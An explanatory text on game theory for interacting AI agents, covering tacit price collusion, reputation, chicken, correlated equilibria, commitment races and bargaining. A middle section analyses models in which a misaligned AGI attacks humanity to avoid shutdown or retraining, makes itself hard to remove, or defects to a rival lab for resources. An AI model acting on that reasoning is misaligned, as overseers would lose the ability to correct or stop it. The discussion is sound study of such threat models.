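Free-riding is easier to prevent when players meet repeatedly than when they meet once. Suppose *n* equal sellers set prices in every round and customers buy from the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the same high price, they share a total profit of 100 per round equally. If they all charge a price equal to their costs, they make nothing. A seller that slightly undercuts the high price takes nearly the whole 100 in that round. To deter this, the sellers could all charge the high price until someone undercuts it, then charge cost price forever after.

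Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit due in the next round. It is below 1 if a seller is impatient or if the market may disappear before the next round. A seller that keeps to the high price can expect

(100/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100/(*n*(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts gets 100 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price is at least as good if 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

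Now suppose one seller cuts its price secretly and the others discover it only after *k* rounds. That seller collects 100 in each of these rounds, worth 100(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) today. The high price lasts if this amount is no more than 100/(*n*(1 − δ)). Cancelling 100/(1 − δ) gives 1 − δᵏ ≤ 1/*n*, so the threshold rises to δ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*k*).

| Sellers | Lowest δ if discovery takes one round | Lowest δ if discovery takes two rounds |
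|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.935 |

If δ is 0.9, eight sellers can sustain the high price when discovery takes one round but not when it takes two. Two sellers can sustain it even when discovery takes six rounds.

Faster repricing helps the sellers sustain high prices only if it also speeds up the discovery of secret discounts. Software can change prices every few seconds, which brings δ close to 1, but the condition with delayed discovery depends on δᵏ, the value today of a unit paid at the moment of discovery. If the sellers still need a day to notice a secret discount, shorter rounds raise both δ and *k* and leave δᵏ unchanged.

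A high price can be an equilibrium above these thresholds, but so can charging cost price in every round, whatever δ is. The calculation therefore cannot show whether sellers will reach the high price. Experiments with language-model agents and studies of pricing software in real markets address that question more directly. The calculation also leaves out the buyers, who are not players in this game but pay the higher price when sellers cooperate.

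### Price wars in which nobody cheated

In the cases so far, everyone eventually learned that an agreement had been broken and what had happened, but groups often learn less. If two agents maintain shared tests and see only the total contribution, each can subtract its own contribution to work out what the other did. If eight agents are each supposed to contribute one unit, a total of seven shows that one of them held back, but the others can't tell which.

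Sellers may not even know whether anyone cheated, because customers also stay away for other reasons. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, not each other's output. The price falls if a firm produces too much, but also if demand is weak. Green and Porter showed that the firms can still hold production down if they respond to any price below a certain trigger by competing normally for a period and then go back to producing less.

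In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work out that none has. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms have to carry them out, because if low prices went unpunished, each firm could overproduce and blame weak demand.

A simplified version with two sellers shows how long such a war must last. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that no customers come in one round out of ten. A seller that sells nothing cannot tell whether this is the reason or whether the other seller undercut it. Whenever it happens, both charge cost price for *T* rounds and then return to the high price. If *V* is what a seller can expect from the start of a high-price round onwards, then

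*V* = 0.9 × (50 + 0.9*V*) + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9ᵀ × *V*.

The first part covers rounds when customers come, and the second covers rounds when they don't. A seller that undercuts once gets 100 if customers come but starts a war either way, so it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.9ᵀ × *V*. With one-round wars, *V* is about 413 and undercutting is worth about 424, so the sellers will undercut. With two-round wars, *V* is about 384 and undercutting is worth about 370, so neither seller gains by undercutting. If the sellers could see each other's prices, they would not need wars after rounds without customers, and each could expect 450. Hidden prices therefore cost each seller about 66, even though neither ever undercuts.

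Noise also reduces the number of sellers who can sustain the high price. With δ at 0.9, up to ten could do so if they saw every price cut at the end of the round. If one round in ten has no customers and the sellers cannot tell why, the limit falls to five, however long the price wars last. An observer who sees two trading agents suddenly cut their prices can't conclude that one of them cheated or malfunctioned, or even that they had been competing before.

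### Reputation

Repeated play can also fail to sustain cooperation if the players know when it will end. Suppose the two agents in the shared-queue game, which tag their jobs "normal" or "urgent", know that they will meet exactly 100 times. In the last round, both will choose "urgent", since their choices can't affect any later round. Nothing they do in round 99 can change this, so they will choose "urgent" there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each agent gets 2 per round, although both could have had 3.

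David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little doubt about a player's type can prevent this. Suppose agent A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is a simple program that plays tit-for-tat, which means it starts with "normal" and then copies A's previous choice. If A always chooses "urgent", it can expect at most 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 202, because B will choose "urgent" from the second round on. A could instead choose "normal" until B first chooses "urgent", and "urgent" from then on. If B is the simple program, A gets 300. If not, the worst case is that B chooses "urgent" immediately, which leaves A with 1 + 99 × 2 = 199. A can therefore expect at least 0.05 × 300 + 0.95 × 199, or about 204, so it does better by starting with "normal" than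 by always choosing "urgent".

If B is not the simple program, it has a reason to act as if it were. Choosing "urgent" for the first time gives B 4 instead of 3 in that round, but it reveals B's type and lowers its payoff by 1 in every later round, so B will wait until near the end to do it. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player fails to cooperate has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the amount of doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in most rounds. But if A suspected instead that B might be a program that always chooses "urgent", A would have no reason to trust B.

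Onlookers give a player further reasons to care about its reputation. Suppose ten rivals approach an agent one after another and each demands a concession. The agent loses 2 if it concedes and 3 if it refuses, because refusing leads to conflict. With a single rival, the agent should concede. With ten, it loses 1 more by refusing the first demand than by conceding, but avoids losing 18 if the other nine then stay away. They will stay away only if they think the agent might be a type that always refuses. If they knew its payoffs for certain, they would expect it to concede to the last rival, and so to the one before, and so on back to the first.

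The same audience can also make honesty the better choice. Suppose an agent gains 5 by delivering bad work and has 20 other clients, each worth 1 in future business. If ten of them hear about it and leave, the agent loses more than it gained, but if only four do, it still comes out ahead. As Baumann notes, reputation supports cooperation only if it is accurate and widely known. An analyst who looked only at the two parties would find it irrational both to refuse at a loss and to deliver honest work.

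### Humanity and an AGI as two players

These effects bear on possible conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein model with just two players in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). By AGI they mean AI systems that are at least as capable as people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. They assume that the AGI has goals its makers did not want and that it could defeat humanity but is not certain to. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AGI down, retraining it or otherwise stopping it from pursuing its goals. For the AGI, it means permanently preventing humans from pursuing theirs. The humans' payoff is listed first.

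| | AGI: attack | AGI: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans: ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and mutual attack is its only equilibrium. The payoffs reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that striking is better than having to defend, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation could instead be a game of chicken or an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely applicable and the hardest of the three to escape.

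One possible remedy is to give the AGI a right not to be shut down or deleted. In the model, humans then exploit the AGI for their own ends instead of destroying it, and the right in effect transfers some amount *t* from the humans' payoff of 5000 to the AGI's payoff of 0. The AGI will obey only if *t* is more than the 1000 it would get by fighting back. The humans must also prefer exploiting the AGI to leaving it alone, since an AGI left alone would attack, so 5000 − *t* must be more than 3000. Any *t* between 1000 and 2000 meets both conditions. But if a successful lone attack is worth 3999 instead of 5000, *t* would have to be above 1000 and below 999, which is impossible, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

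Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one under which an AGI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade benefits both sides, and an attack would end all future trade. Suppose trade gives each side an extra 100 in every round of peace, starting with the present one. An attack on a peaceful opponent gains 2000 but loses 100/(1 − δ), so it brings no net gain if δ is at least 0.95. Trade would then turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring.

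### Changing the players

Salib and Goldstein treat each side as one player partly because standard models of war treat nations that way. They also argue that millions of copies of one AGI with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, and that the first AGI might discourage investment in others. The forum draft *From Conflict to Coexistence* (2025) keeps two players but changes the human side of their model. It first gives humanity closer economic ties to the AGI, then replaces humanity with the laboratory that built the AGI, and finally with a state that relies on the AGI for national security.

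| Human side | AGI's payoff: lone attack / peace | Human side's payoff: lone attack / peace | Equilibria without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, original model | 5000 / 3000 | 5000 / 3000 | Mutual attack |
| Humanity, moderate ties | 4000 / 3500 | 3000 / 3500 | Mutual attack |
| Humanity, deep ties | 3000 / 4000 | 2000 / 4000 | Mutual attack, peace |
| Lab, AGI still dependent | 1500 / 4000 | 2000 / 4000 | Mutual attack, peace |
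| Lab, AGI more independent | 5000 / 4000 | 2000 / 4000 | Mutual attack |
| State | 1800 / 3600 | 1500 / 3500 | Mutual attack, peace |

Peace is an equilibrium only if neither side can gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. An AGI that depends on its lab for hardware and maintenance cannot gain by attacking it, but may be able to once it has other sources of support. The draft concludes that an AGI's early dependence creates a temporary opportunity for cooperation. The draft's payoffs are invented, like those of the original model, so they illustrate how dependence could affect incentives but don't measure the size of the effect.

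The draft is too pessimistic about the version with a state. This game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each side attacks with a probability of 77–78%. These probabilities mark the point at which attacking and ignoring are equally good, but the draft treats them as a sign of a strong bias towards conflict. The state does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the AGI's chance of attacking is below about 77%, and the AGI does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the state's chance is below about 78%. So with these payoffs, each side needs only modest trust in the other to prefer peace.

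The draft then gives each side a third option: the AGI can make itself hard to remove, and the state can offer it computing power and a limited political role under safeguards. If both take it, each gets 4800, and the draft calls this the only pure-strategy equilibrium. By the draft's own payoffs, however, mutual attack is also an equilibrium. If one side attacks, the other gets 500 whether it attacks or chooses the new option, so it gains nothing by switching. This equilibrium is fragile, but it means that mutual attack is an equilibrium in every version of the game, though not always the only one.

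The draft includes only headings for games between a lab, a state and an AGI, and for games between two states that each have an AGI. Adding players would weaken the assumption of two fixed camps. Suppose two labs and an AGI compete for 300 units of resources, and any two of them can shut out the third. If the labs agree to contain the AGI and take 150 each, the AGI can offer one of them 200 and keep 100. Salib and Goldstein mention that an AGI might try to move to its owner's competitor in return for resources or some freedom. The lab that accepts could then lose its share too, because the excluded lab can offer the AGI 150 and keep 150.

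Treating humanity as one player also hides a conflict of interest among humans. As Salib and Goldstein observe, the company that shuts down an unwanted AGI gets most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone the AGI might expect to side with the company. A company could therefore attack when humanity as a whole would be better off waiting. Their argument for contracts depends less on having two players, because more trading partners mean more trade to lose, and AIs that see a government honour its contracts with others have more reason to trust it. But any company or government that breaks such a contract keeps the gain for itself, while the loss of trust harms all of them.

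## Theory: the chicken game

In chicken, neither player wants to give way, but both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken". Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this contest.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Suppose agents A and B each have a job to run on the same machine. Each can run its job in full ("straight") or in a reduced form that needs less memory ("swerve"). The machine can hold one full job and one reduced job, but two full jobs exhaust its memory and both crash.

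| | B: swerve | B: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A: straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent's best action depends on what the other does. If B swerves, A gets 7 by going straight and 6 by swerving. If B goes straight, A gets 0 by going straight and 2 by swerving. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one agent goes straight and the other swerves. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Their combined payoff is highest, at 12, when both swerve, but this isn't an equilibrium because either agent could gain 1 by going straight instead.

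An agent that prepares for the worst will swerve, which guarantees it a payoff of at least 2. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent that knows the agent is cautious can exploit this by going straight and getting 7.

In a third equilibrium, both agents mix. Suppose B swerves with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* from swerving and 7*p* from going straight. If one of these were larger, A would always choose that action, so A will mix only if they are equal, which means *p* = 2/3. The same calculation applies to B, so each agent goes straight one third of the time. Their jobs crash with probability 1/9, and each agent's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67.

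Agents crash less often when crashes are worse for them. Suppose a crash also corrupts the clients' data, so that each agent gets −20 instead of 0. Going straight now gives A an average of 7*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + 4*p* when *p* is 22/23. Each agent then goes straight with probability 1/23, so the probability of a crash falls to 1/529, and each agent's expected payoff rises to about 5.83. In general, if a crash pays −*k*, each agent goes straight with probability 1/(3 + *k*).

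This is a reason to like severe penalties, but only if the agents really play the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, A's probability of swerving has to make B indifferent between swerving and going straight, so it depends on B's payoffs and not on A's own. If a crash pays A −20 but B still gets 0, A goes straight one third of the time and B only one time in 23. A has more to lose, yet its expected payoff is 5.83, while B's is only 4.67. It seems more likely that A would swerve and B, expecting this, would go straight. That outcome is also an equilibrium, but the payoffs alone don't determine which one the agents will reach.

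### How chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma

A player in chicken ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as going straight alone, both swerving, swerving alone, and both going straight. The prisoner's dilemma reverses the last two. Suppose the machine slowed down instead of crashing, so that each agent got 3 when both went straight. A would then do better by going straight whatever B did, getting 7 instead of 6 if B swerved and 3 instead of 2 if B went straight. The same is true for B, so both would go straight and get 3, which is less than the 4.67 they could expect by mixing in the original game. Making a shared machine fail less severely can therefore leave its users worse off, because only the risk of a crash gave them a reason to swerve.

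### Mixing without dice

Mixed equilibria are puzzling because a player that finds both actions equally good has no reason to choose them with the exact probabilities the equilibrium requires. John Harsanyi offered an explanation in 1973, now known as the purification theorem. He showed that small private differences in payoff can produce the same frequencies even if no player randomises.

Suppose reducing a job takes some work, which costs its agent between 0 and 0.1. Every amount in this range is equally likely, and each agent knows only its own cost. An agent swerves if its cost is below some threshold *t* and goes straight otherwise, so it swerves with probability *p* = *t*/0.1. If its cost is exactly *t*, the two actions must be equally good:

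2 + 4*p* − *t* = 7*p*, so *t* = 2 − 3*p*.

Solving the two equations gives *p* = 2/3.1, or about 0.645, and a threshold of about 0.065. Each agent does what is best given its own cost, but the other agent cannot see that cost, so its choice looks random to the other agent, with a 64.5% chance of swerving. If the costs ranged only from 0 to 0.01, this probability would be 66.4%, and it approaches two thirds as the range shrinks.

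In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) interprets probabilities in games similarly. Each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. So an analyst who sees two programs crash one time in nine can't conclude that either contains a random-number generator.

Purification requires the private differences to be independent. If both agents have the same kind of job and therefore the same cost, they always make the same choice. With the threshold above, they would crash more than a third of the time instead of about one time in eight.

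### Hawks and doves

Biologists call the same game hawk–dove. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals competing for food or mates often avoid a serious fight. Two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, while a dove only makes threatening displays and retreats if the other attacks. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves get *V*/2 each on average. Two hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its payoff by *C*, and the other takes the resource, so each can expect (*V* − *C*)/2. In hawk–dove, *C* is greater than *V*. If it were smaller, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

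If *h* is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk's expected payoff is *h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V* and a dove's is (1 − *h*)*V*/2. The hawk's advantage is therefore (*V* − *hC*)/2, which is positive when *h* is below *V*/*C* and negative when it is above, so the share of hawks moves toward *V*/*C*. If *V* is 2 and *C* is 6, a third of the animals will be hawks. The animals don't need to calculate anything, because the more successful type leaves more offspring. The same could happen among software agents if developers copied whichever settings had earned the most. The model doesn't distinguish between a population in which a third of the agents always go straight and one in which every agent goes straight a third of the time.

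The result is different if two groups meet only each other, as when one firm's agents always face another firm's. Suppose the first firm's agents go straight slightly more often than in the mixed equilibrium. The second firm's agents then do better by swerving, which gives the first firm's agents even more reason to go straight. Eventually one firm's agents always go straight and the other's always swerve, even if the firms started out almost identical.

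A visible difference in roles can have the same effect within one group. An animal that already holds a territory usually fights for it, and the intruder usually retreats. The reverse would be equally stable, and in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an intruder appears. Software agents could likewise let the job that started first keep its memory, as long as both agents can tell which job started first.

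### Traffic lights for software

A rule based on who came first prevents crashes, but one agent always gets only 2. A coordinator can do better for the pair by privately recommending actions that form a correlated equilibrium. In Aumann's example, which has the same payoffs as the two jobs, the coordinator draws one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability, and tells each agent only its own action.

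If the coordinator tells A to go straight, A knows that B's instruction is to swerve. Obeying gives A 7 and disobeying gives it 6. If the coordinator tells A to swerve, B is equally likely to have either instruction. A can then expect (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. A does best by obeying in both cases, and so does B. Each can expect (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, which is more than the 4.67 from mixing.

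The coordinator can raise each agent's expected payoff from 5 to 5.25 by choosing "both swerve" with probability one half and each of the two outcomes where only one agent swerves with probability one quarter. An agent told to swerve then knows that the other will also swerve with probability two thirds. It can expect 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 by obeying and 7 × 2/3 = 14/3 by disobeying, so it has no reason to disobey. If the coordinator recommended "both swerve" any more often, an agent told to swerve would go straight. A designer might still prefer the version with an expected payoff of 5, because a small error in the assumed payoffs wouldn't make disobeying worthwhile.

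Both versions work only if each agent's instruction is hidden from the other. If the agents could see that the coordinator had told both of them to swerve, each would want to go straight. The coordinator also helps less when crashes are very bad for the agents. If the payoff from a crash is −20, the best correlated equilibrium gives each agent about 5.88, only 0.05 more than the mixed-strategy equilibrium, because the agents rarely go straight even without a coordinator.

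The simplest traffic light for software is a lock, which only one program can hold at a time. The agent that gets it runs its full job and the other runs the reduced version. If each gets the lock half the time, each has an expected payoff of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. This is slightly less than they would get by mixing, because the lock prevents crashes but also prevents both agents from swerving. A queue that serves agents in order of arrival has the same limitation. But in the hawk–dove game, two doves get no more in total than a hawk and a dove, so a lock works as well as any other coordinator. A scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, could raise each agent's expected payoff in the memory game to 5 or 5.25 if it sent each agent a separate message.

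Many file locks are only advisory, so a program that ignores them can still write to the file. Such a lock works like a recommendation, so the designer has to check that obeying it is in each agent's interest. If the operating system enforces the lock, the agents can no longer both go straight, so the game is no longer chicken.

A coordinator that can only advise is no help in a prisoner's dilemma. Aumann gives an example in which both players get 1 in equilibrium but could average 3 if they tossed a coin to decide who gives way. A player told to give way would always do better by refusing, so the scheme fails. For the same reason, advice alone would not stop the agents in the shared queue from tagging every job "urgent".

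Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review recent laboratory experiments and report that a large majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations. They add that it is hard to tell why, so the experiments don't show that people check whether following them is in their interest. They also note that in a two-player zero-sum game, correlation cannot give both players more than a Nash equilibrium does.

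### Winning by being unable to swerve

A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins at chicken, because the other driver can now choose only between swerving and crashing. Suppose agent A's developer removes the code for running the job in reduced form, and B can verify this. B now gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves, and losing an option has raised A's payoff to 7.

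This supports Phelps's claim that an agent with less capacity can beat one with more. A short script that always requests the full amount of memory can get a payoff of 7 against a sophisticated planner, because the planner correctly concludes that it should give way. This works only if the planner notices the commitment, believes it and cares about the crash. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but delays announcing it, so it deters nobody. A threat that the agent could still withdraw is not a commitment, and whether others believe the threat depends on what they know about the agent's willingness to accept a crash.

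The script also gives an agent an advantage only while few enough others use it. Suppose a population contains committed agents, which always go straight, and flexible agents, which swerve when they recognise a committed one and play the mixed equilibrium among themselves. If *k* is the share of committed agents, the expected payoff is 7(1 − *k*) for a committed agent and 2*k* + 14/3 × (1 − *k*) for a flexible one. These are equal when *k* is 7/13, or about 54%.

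| | Nobody can commit | Some agents commit |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 4.67 | 3.23 |
| Share of meetings that end in a crash | 11% | 31% |

The ability to commit helps the first agents that use it, but once enough agents commit, everyone, including the committed agents, does worse than if nobody could commit.

### Commitment races

If the first player to commit wins, every player has a reason to commit quickly. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers consequentialists, agents that choose actions entirely on the basis of their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore benefits from committing before it learns about the other's commitments, even if it hasn't yet thought carefully about what to commit to. Two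 agents that do this without knowing about each other can make commitments that are disastrous for both.

"Before" refers here to what an agent knows, not to clock time. An agent that works out what the other will do and then decides becomes the second player, even if the two never communicate. It might do better by not thinking about the other agent at all.

Commitments can lead to conflict even when they aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they use different definitions of a fair bargain. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose agents A and B have to divide 100 units of computing time, of which A can use at most 50. The first rule gives each agent 50.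 The second gives A about 33 and B about 67, because each then gets two thirds of its maximum. If A follows the first rule and B the second, each will consider the other a bully and be committed to punishing it.

One objection is that people rarely make threats this destructive. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had. He also thinks concern for reputation might restrain such systems less than it restrains people. He accepts that reputation usually matters more than a single threat when the stakes are low, and he does not claim that disaster is the default outcome. The argument therefore concerns rare encounters with very high stakes, and assumes that agents can make binding commitments before they understand their implications.

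A common reply is that a sensible agent would commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones just often enough to make them unprofitable. For example, if an agent considers an equal split of 100 units fair and the other agent demands 60, the first accepts with 80% probability. The second can then expect only 48 units, less than the 50 it would have received by asking for an equal split. Agents can also make conditional commitments, such as promising to cooperate if and only if the other does. This works well in a prisoner's dilemma, particularly if the agents are programs that can read each other's code, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

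Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on conflict between advanced AI systems, answers that chicken is harder because the players want different outcomes. The rule for rejecting unfair demands deters greed only if the other agent adjusts its demand to the rule. But the fair agent chose its own demand without adjusting to the other agent, so that nobody could exploit it. The other agent may have reasoned the same way and committed to demanding 60 because it expects most opponents to give in. In the example, the fair agent then gets 32 units on average, and both agents get nothing one time in five.

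The rule would also work if all sufficiently capable agents adopted it and agreed on what is fair. DiGiovanni doubts that they will. The best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so agents that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods. He also considers Yudkowsky's fallback for agents that disagree about fairness. Each agent offers a series of deals that are gradually worse for both sides, and worse for itself than for the other, until the two series meet. This avoids a fight, and neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair. But an agent confident of getting its way without this procedure may refuse to take part, because removing the danger of a fight gives the other side less reason to keep its demands low.

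The payoffs determine how confident each agent must be that the other will swerve before both go straight and crash. In the original game, an agent does better by going straight if it thinks the other will swerve with a probability above two thirds, so two agents that each put this probability at 70% will crash. If the payoff from a crash is −20, each would have to be more than 95.6% sure. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore strongest for conflicts that do little harm compared with the value of the prize, and otherwise requires very overconfident agents. He expects that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and that greedy demands won't be the norm because fewer opponents accept them.

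Aumann's main theorem is that if all agents start from the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff, their play will form a correlated equilibrium even without a coordinator. In the original chicken game, this limits crashes to one in five, because an agent that goes straight must think the other is at least twice as likely to swerve as to go straight. If the agents start from different probabilities, they can crash every time. Agents trained by different companies on different data could easily differ in this way.

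No one seems to have a complete solution. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could avoid the problem by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster. Another proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment after seeing what the others have done. The procedure could start new races, and it helps only if the agents adopt it before they commit.

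### When one of many has to give way

With more than two players, it may be enough for one of them to give way. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) studies a group in which any member can make a sacrifice that benefits everyone. Suppose *n* monitoring agents notice that a shared database is failing. If at least one interrupts its own work to repair it, every agent gains *b*, but each agent that volunteers loses *c*, which is less than *b*. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. An agent should therefore volunteer if it expects that nobody else will, and wait if it expects that somebody will.

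In the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, each one waits with some probability *q*. A volunteer gets *b* − *c* for certain. An agent that waits gets *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 agents wait too, so it can expect *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). Setting these equal gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The probability that nobody volunteers is *q*ⁿ, which is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the results are as follows:

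| Agents | Chance that a given agent volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding agents makes the repair less likely, even though any one of them could do it. The chance that nobody volunteers rises toward 20% as the group grows. Each agent's expected payoff is 8 whatever the size of the group, the same as it could guarantee itself by volunteering. As Diekmann points out, players therefore gain nothing on average by mixing instead of always volunteering.

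People don't quite behave this way. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, tested groups of different sizes in the laboratory. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, which contradicts the theory. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by adding random noise to the players' choices. Even a little noise matters in a large group. If each of 100 agents volunteered only 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to its payoff, there would be no volunteer in only 0.6% of cases. Kopányi-Peuker (2019), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, had people play once in groups of between 3 and about 100, and found that willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell steadily with group size. A higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups.

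Some people also prefer to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a group $10 except one unlucky member. Any of the others could offer to give up a small amount so that this person would also get a payment, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Subjects could volunteer immediately, during the next 30 seconds, at the last moment or not at all. Someone who only wants the unlucky person to get help should wait to see if another member will pay, so the paper treats an immediate offer as a sign that the subject wanted to be the helper. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, 22% of subjects were of this type. The share was 36% when the organisers publicly identified the volunteers who paid, and 15% when helping cost $4 and was anonymous.

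If 22% of monitoring agents always volunteered, a group of ten would lack a volunteer only about 8% of the time, even if none of the other agents ever helped. But a developer who controls all ten can make one responsible for repairs. The dilemma is more serious when the agents belong to different firms, because each firm would rather have another firm's agent do the work.

### Telling chicken from other games

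To find out whether an interaction is chicken, one can ask what an agent should do if it is certain that the other will go straight, and what it should do if it is certain that the other will swerve. If the answers are the same for both agents, there are four possibilities:

| Best reply to "straight" | Best reply to "swerve" | Game | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Straight | Chicken | Two jobs that crash if both run in full |
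| Straight | Straight | Prisoner's dilemma, if both would gain by swerving together | The shared queue |
| Straight | Swerve | Assurance game | Two halves of a program that need the same data format |
| Swerve | Swerve | No conflict | Two jobs that gain nothing from extra memory |

Salib and Goldstein's model of humanity and an AGI would be a game of chicken if war left each side with less than the payoff of 0 it gets by ignoring an attack. A side that expected an attack would then do better to submit than to fight back. So whether the conflict is chicken depends on whether war would be worse than surrender, which is very hard to estimate for a conflict that has never happened.

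For software agents, the relevant payoffs are the ones that guide their choices, which may differ from what their owners care about. Suppose an agent scores zero both when its job crashes and when the job finishes too late because it ran in reduced form. The agent then has nothing to lose by going straight, even if the crash costs its owner a lot of money. For the game to be chicken, the crash must also hurt both sides. If B's job can restart from a backup, so that B gets 3 when both go straight while A still gets 0, B will always go straight. A will then swerve, so there is only one equilibrium.

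The order of moves also matters. If B sees A's move before choosing, A can go straight and B will swerve. Agents that meet repeatedly have more options than the table shows. They could agree to both swerve every time, and that if one goes straight, it must swerve in every later round while the other goes straight. An agent that breaks the agreement gets 7 once and 2 per round afterwards, instead of 6 every time. It gains nothing by doing so if the discount factor δ is at least 0.2. In the shared-queue game, an agreement to use "normal" until someone cheats holds only if δ is at least 0.5.

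When the payoffs are unclear, an experimenter can visibly bind one agent to go straight and see what the other does. In chicken, the second agent should swerve more often. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should go straight whether or not the first agent is bound, and in an assurance game, it should go straight more often when the first agent is bound.

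## Theory: private information, bargaining and signalling

In the simplest version of chicken, each player knows how bad a crash would be for the other. When this is private information, two parties can end up in a fight that both wanted to avoid, even if neither has committed itself to a course of action. The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of how this happens, using war as the example. Economists have studied how a party might prove what only it knows.

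### Fearon's puzzle

War destroys lives and property, so it leaves the two sides with less to divide. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments don't avoid these losses by agreeing on a division in advance. In his example, two people have to divide $100. If they fight, it costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Such a split always exists if the parties can divide the prize finely enough and don't enjoy gambling for its own sake.

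Many common explanations of war don't solve this puzzle. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose a costly fight over a settlement. Fearon accepts three explanations. The parties may have private information and a reason to lie about it, they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, or the prize may be indivisible. He finds indivisibility the least convincing, because the parties can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts.

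A small example shows the effect of private information. Two agents from different firms have to divide ten hours on a machine. The proposer offers the responder a number of hours, and the responder accepts or fights. If they fight, they keep interrupting each other's jobs and lose two of the ten hours. How they share the other eight depends on how quickly the responder's job restarts, which the proposer can't see.

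| | Proposer's hours after a fight | Responder's hours after a fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak responder (slow restarts)** | 7 | 1 |
| **Strong responder (fast restarts)** | 4 | 4 |

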